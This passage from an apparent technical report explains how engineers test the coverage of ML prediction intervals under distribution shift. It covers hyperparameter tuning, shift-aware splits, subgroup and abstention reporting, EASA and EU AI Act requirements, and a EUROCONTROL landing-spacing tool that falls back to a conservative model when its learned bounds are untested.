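Before testing, the engineer has to choose the model's settings, such as the depth of its trees or the kernel of a Gaussian process, and usually keeps those that score best on held-out source data. Lawal and colleagues examined whether this choice also improves the intervals under shift. For each method, they tried several settings, usually eight, and compared the default with the setting that had the best Winkler score on source data.

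Larger gains on the source validation data tended to come with larger gains on the test data without shift (rank correlation 0.33) and under soft shift (0.40), but hardly at all under hard shift (0.04). The tuned model scored better than the default in 59% of cases without shift, 58% under soft shift and 49% under hard shift, where tuning was no better than chance. Each correlation uses 280 comparisons, but they come from only seven datasets, so it is less precise than it would be with 280 independent comparisons. Still, the hard-shift result is what one would expect if source data contain no information about the target region.

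The average effect under hard shift is small, but some individual effects are very large. Kernel selection lowered the conformal Gaussian process's coverage on the naval data and made its Winkler score 419% worse, while on the energy data it raised coverage and made the score 60% better. Reweighting the validation data by the density ratio would not have helped, because the ratio is infinite under extrapolation.

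Lawal and colleagues recommend reporting results for several kernels or architectures where users expect extrapolation. If two models fit the source data equally well but give intervals of 30–36 MPa and 48–54 MPa for the same 90-day specimen, the engineer knows before testing the specimen that at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the intervals are right, since models of the same type can have the same error.

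A tester can use target outcomes to choose between candidates, but doing so weakens the evidence for the one she chooses. If she fixes five candidates in advance, she can test each at 99% confidence, which takes 90 cases without a miss instead of the 59 needed at 95%. By the union bound, she can then be 95% confident that whichever passing candidate she picks has at least 95% coverage.

### Tests along the deployment variable

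A random split would have hidden the benchmark's coverage losses under hard shift. Lawal and colleagues therefore advise engineers to split the data by the variable that will change in use, such as age, operating condition, fault type or calendar time.

When no target outcomes exist yet, the engineer can test extrapolation within her own data. She trains and calibrates on specimens up to 7 days old, tests on 14-day and 28-day ones, and then repeats the test with a 14-day limit. Lawal and colleagues used one threshold per dataset and suggest varying it to show how coverage falls as the shift becomes more severe. If the intervals fail between day 14 and day 28, nobody should trust them at day 90. Passing is much weaker evidence that they will hold at day 90, because a reaction that starts after day 28 would not affect these tests.

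The first real target outcomes are therefore valuable, even if there are too few to establish coverage. Lawal and colleagues suggest comparing the residuals for these outcomes with those from validation. Suppose errors are Gaussian with mean zero, and ten new specimens have twice the root-mean-square error found in validation. If the error distribution had not changed, this would happen less than once in 10,000 tests. So ten specimens can be enough to reject the intervals, although even if the intervals contained all ten outcomes, this would support only 74% coverage.

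### Width, subgroups and abstention

Intervals can have good coverage and still be useless, so Lawal and colleagues recommend also reporting width, subgroup coverage and prediction error. The engineer should check whether the intervals are narrow enough for the decision. An interval of ±12 MPa was acceptable for the earlier beam, whose predicted strength was 12 MPa above what it needed, but it would be too wide for a beam with a margin of 5 MPa.

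Testing subgroups separately requires more specimens. To show 95% coverage in each of four age bands, the engineer needs 59 specimens per band without a miss, or 236 in all. To be 95% confident in all four claims together, she needs 86 per band, or 344 in all. The benchmark includes results for any subgroup with at least 15 test points. That is reasonable for comparing methods over several runs, but even if all 15 points are covered, the engineer can be 95% confident only that coverage is at least 82%.

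Some groups that matter for safety are defined by the outcome being predicted. The turbofan bands group cycles by the engine's true remaining life, which an operator learns only when the engine fails. A test can show that intervals often miss near the end of life, but the operator does not know which band a running engine is in and so cannot use the band to decide when to widen the interval.

If a method can abstain, the test report should give the number of cases it answered, the coverage among them and the share of abstentions. Suppose a method abstains on 150 of 200 requests and its intervals cover the true value in the remaining 50. Counting each abstention as an infinite interval gives 200 hits, which would support a claim of 98.5% coverage at 95% confidence, but the 50 finite intervals support only 94%. The operator also needs a plan for the abstentions, which the interval test does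 not evaluate. The plan could be a conservative default, a larger safety margin, review by a specialist or a new measurement.

### What aviation guidance and the EU AI Act require

Aviation has some of the most detailed public guidance on evidence of this kind. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA describes the paper's objectives as a first usable set rather than definitive guidance. Applicants can use them to prepare for approval until formal rules exist.

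One objective is that applicants provide quantifiable generalization bounds, which limit the gap between a model's error in development and its error in operation. The bound must hold with a stated probability over the random draw of the data. EASA gives an example that depends on the VC dimension d of the model family, the number of training points n and the permitted failure probability δ:

gap < √[(d log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n].

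For d = 1,000, n = 100,000 and δ = 5%, the limit is 23 percentage points if the error is a miss rate. Reducing it to one point would take about 125 million training points. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless an unreasonable amount of data is available. It suggests instead using bounds computed from a large test set, which do not depend on the model's complexity.

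The exact binomial limit is such a bound if the applicant chooses misses as the error to measure. EASA's objectives for the learning process set no coverage figure and let the applicant choose the metrics and their acceptable levels. These bounds assume that operational cases come from the same distribution as the test cases, so, like split conformal prediction, they can fail when the distribution shifts.

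EASA expects the test data to be independent of the training and validation data, meaning they share no data points. A random split of the turbofan rows would meet that definition but still overstate coverage on new engines. EASA calls for stricter independence in more critical applications, and an applicant with repeated measurements should cite this to justify splitting by asset. EASA also warns that changing a model after verification may invalidate the test set and require a new one.

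The guidance requires the applicant to list the parameters of the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the model is intended. The applicant must also check the model's stability throughout this domain, including edge cases, and test its robustness with some cases outside the training distribution. Stefani (2026) interprets the guidance as requiring proof that the domain is complete. Testing every combination of conditions is rarely possible. Dividing each of the concrete model's eight inputs into three ranges gives 6,561 combinations, and testing 59 specimens for each would require about 387,000 specimens.

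A list of permitted input ranges also does not determine coverage. As in the earlier examples about concrete, a new mix of ages or an altered cement can lower coverage while every recorded input stays within its original range. A coverage claim therefore needs to either state the mix of cases within the domain that it applies to or give separate figures for the groups that could become more common.

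EASA (2026) includes performance monitoring after approval in its description of AI assurance. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, it suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect declining performance and data drift. An applicant could answer with a sequential test of the miss rate. Intervals that adapt during operation may be harder to get approved, because Issue 02 rules out systems capable of online learning. Adaptive conformal inference changes the interval width but not the model, so an applicant would need to ask EASA whether the exclusion applies.

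EASA is turning the guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. This rulemaking builds on Issue 02, according to EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. EASA (2026) also invited comments until August on a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous systems.

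The proposed specifications respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and requires providers to declare the accuracy metrics and levels in the instructions for use. The article does not prescribe interval coverage or any minimum figure. The Act affects aviation through an amendment to the EU's basic aviation regulation, so aviation applicants will mainly deal with EASA's rules. For high-risk systems generally, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

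### A spacing tool for landing aircraft

EASA's concept paper works through a case where prediction bounds are part of the safety argument. The case is a tool that EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organization, developed to show controllers how far apart to space landing aircraft. Controllers traditionally use fixed distances, partly to protect each aircraft from the wake turbulence of the one ahead. A strong headwind slows aircraft over the ground, so the same distance takes longer to fly and fewer aircraft can land per hour. The tool instead keeps a minimum time between aircraft and converts it into a distance for the current wind.

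One learned model predicts how long the following aircraft will take to fly the final approach. Other models add buffers for the uncertainty in that prediction. The buffers work as one-sided prediction bounds, because only a separation that is too short endangers the aircraft.

EUROCONTROL based the coverage targets on separations that aviation already accepts, because the aim is to be as safe as before. It took the times between aircraft spaced at the traditional minimum distance in low wind and found their 1%, 10% and 50% quantiles. With the new tool, at most 1% of aircraft pairs may be separated by less than the first quantile, at most 10% by less than the second and at most 50% by less than the third. The 1% target corresponds to a one-sided bound with 99% coverage.

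The tool limits where it uses the learned models:

1. On data not used for training, developers divide the aircraft pairs into subsets by features such as wind, runway, aircraft type and airline.
2. For each subset, they compare the observed error rates and the upper confidence limits on those rates with the targets, allowing a small tolerance.
3. In operation, the tool uses the learned models only for subsets that passed. Otherwise it uses a conservative model without machine learning.
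4. It takes the largest distance required by the three wake targets, but never more than the traditional wake minimum. It then increases this distance if radar separation or the time the leading aircraft needs to clear the runway requires more.

The fallback handles the sample-size problem well. Showing an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 independent pairs without an error, which may take years to collect for a rare aircraft type. Until then, the tool uses the conservative model, and the airport loses some landing capacity instead of relying on an untested bound. The tolerance reduces the data needed but weakens the claim. With a tolerance of half a percentage point, 199 error-free pairs would be enough, but they would show only that the error rate is at most 1.5%.

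The requirements also include a check on an independent local test set, both as a whole and in subsets. The developers select subsets that performed well, and some may have done so by chance. Among 100 subsets with true error rates exactly at the permitted limit, about five would pass a test at 95% confidence. A test set that played no part in the selection can expose such subsets. Developers must also compare the learned results with a physics-based model and investigate the largest differences, which could reveal errors in conditions with few landings.

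*Probabilistic Prediction of Separation Buffer to Compensate for the Closing Effect* uses a quantile regression forest for a similar landing problem. The forest gives a prediction interval and a full distribution of flying times, which a controller could use to set a buffer. Such forests lost much of their coverage under hard shift in the engineering benchmark, so a tool based on one would need the same subset tests and a similar fallback.

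EUROCONTROL's safety assessment is generic, so each air navigation provider must still carry out its own before using the tool. The provider can check error rates on local landings, but pairs that land in the same hour experience much of the same wind, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of pairs spread over different hours. The tool also chooses between the learned and conservative models based only on inputs. If an airline changed how its pilots slow down on final approach, the tool would keep using the learned models until someone compared the new landing times with the bounds.
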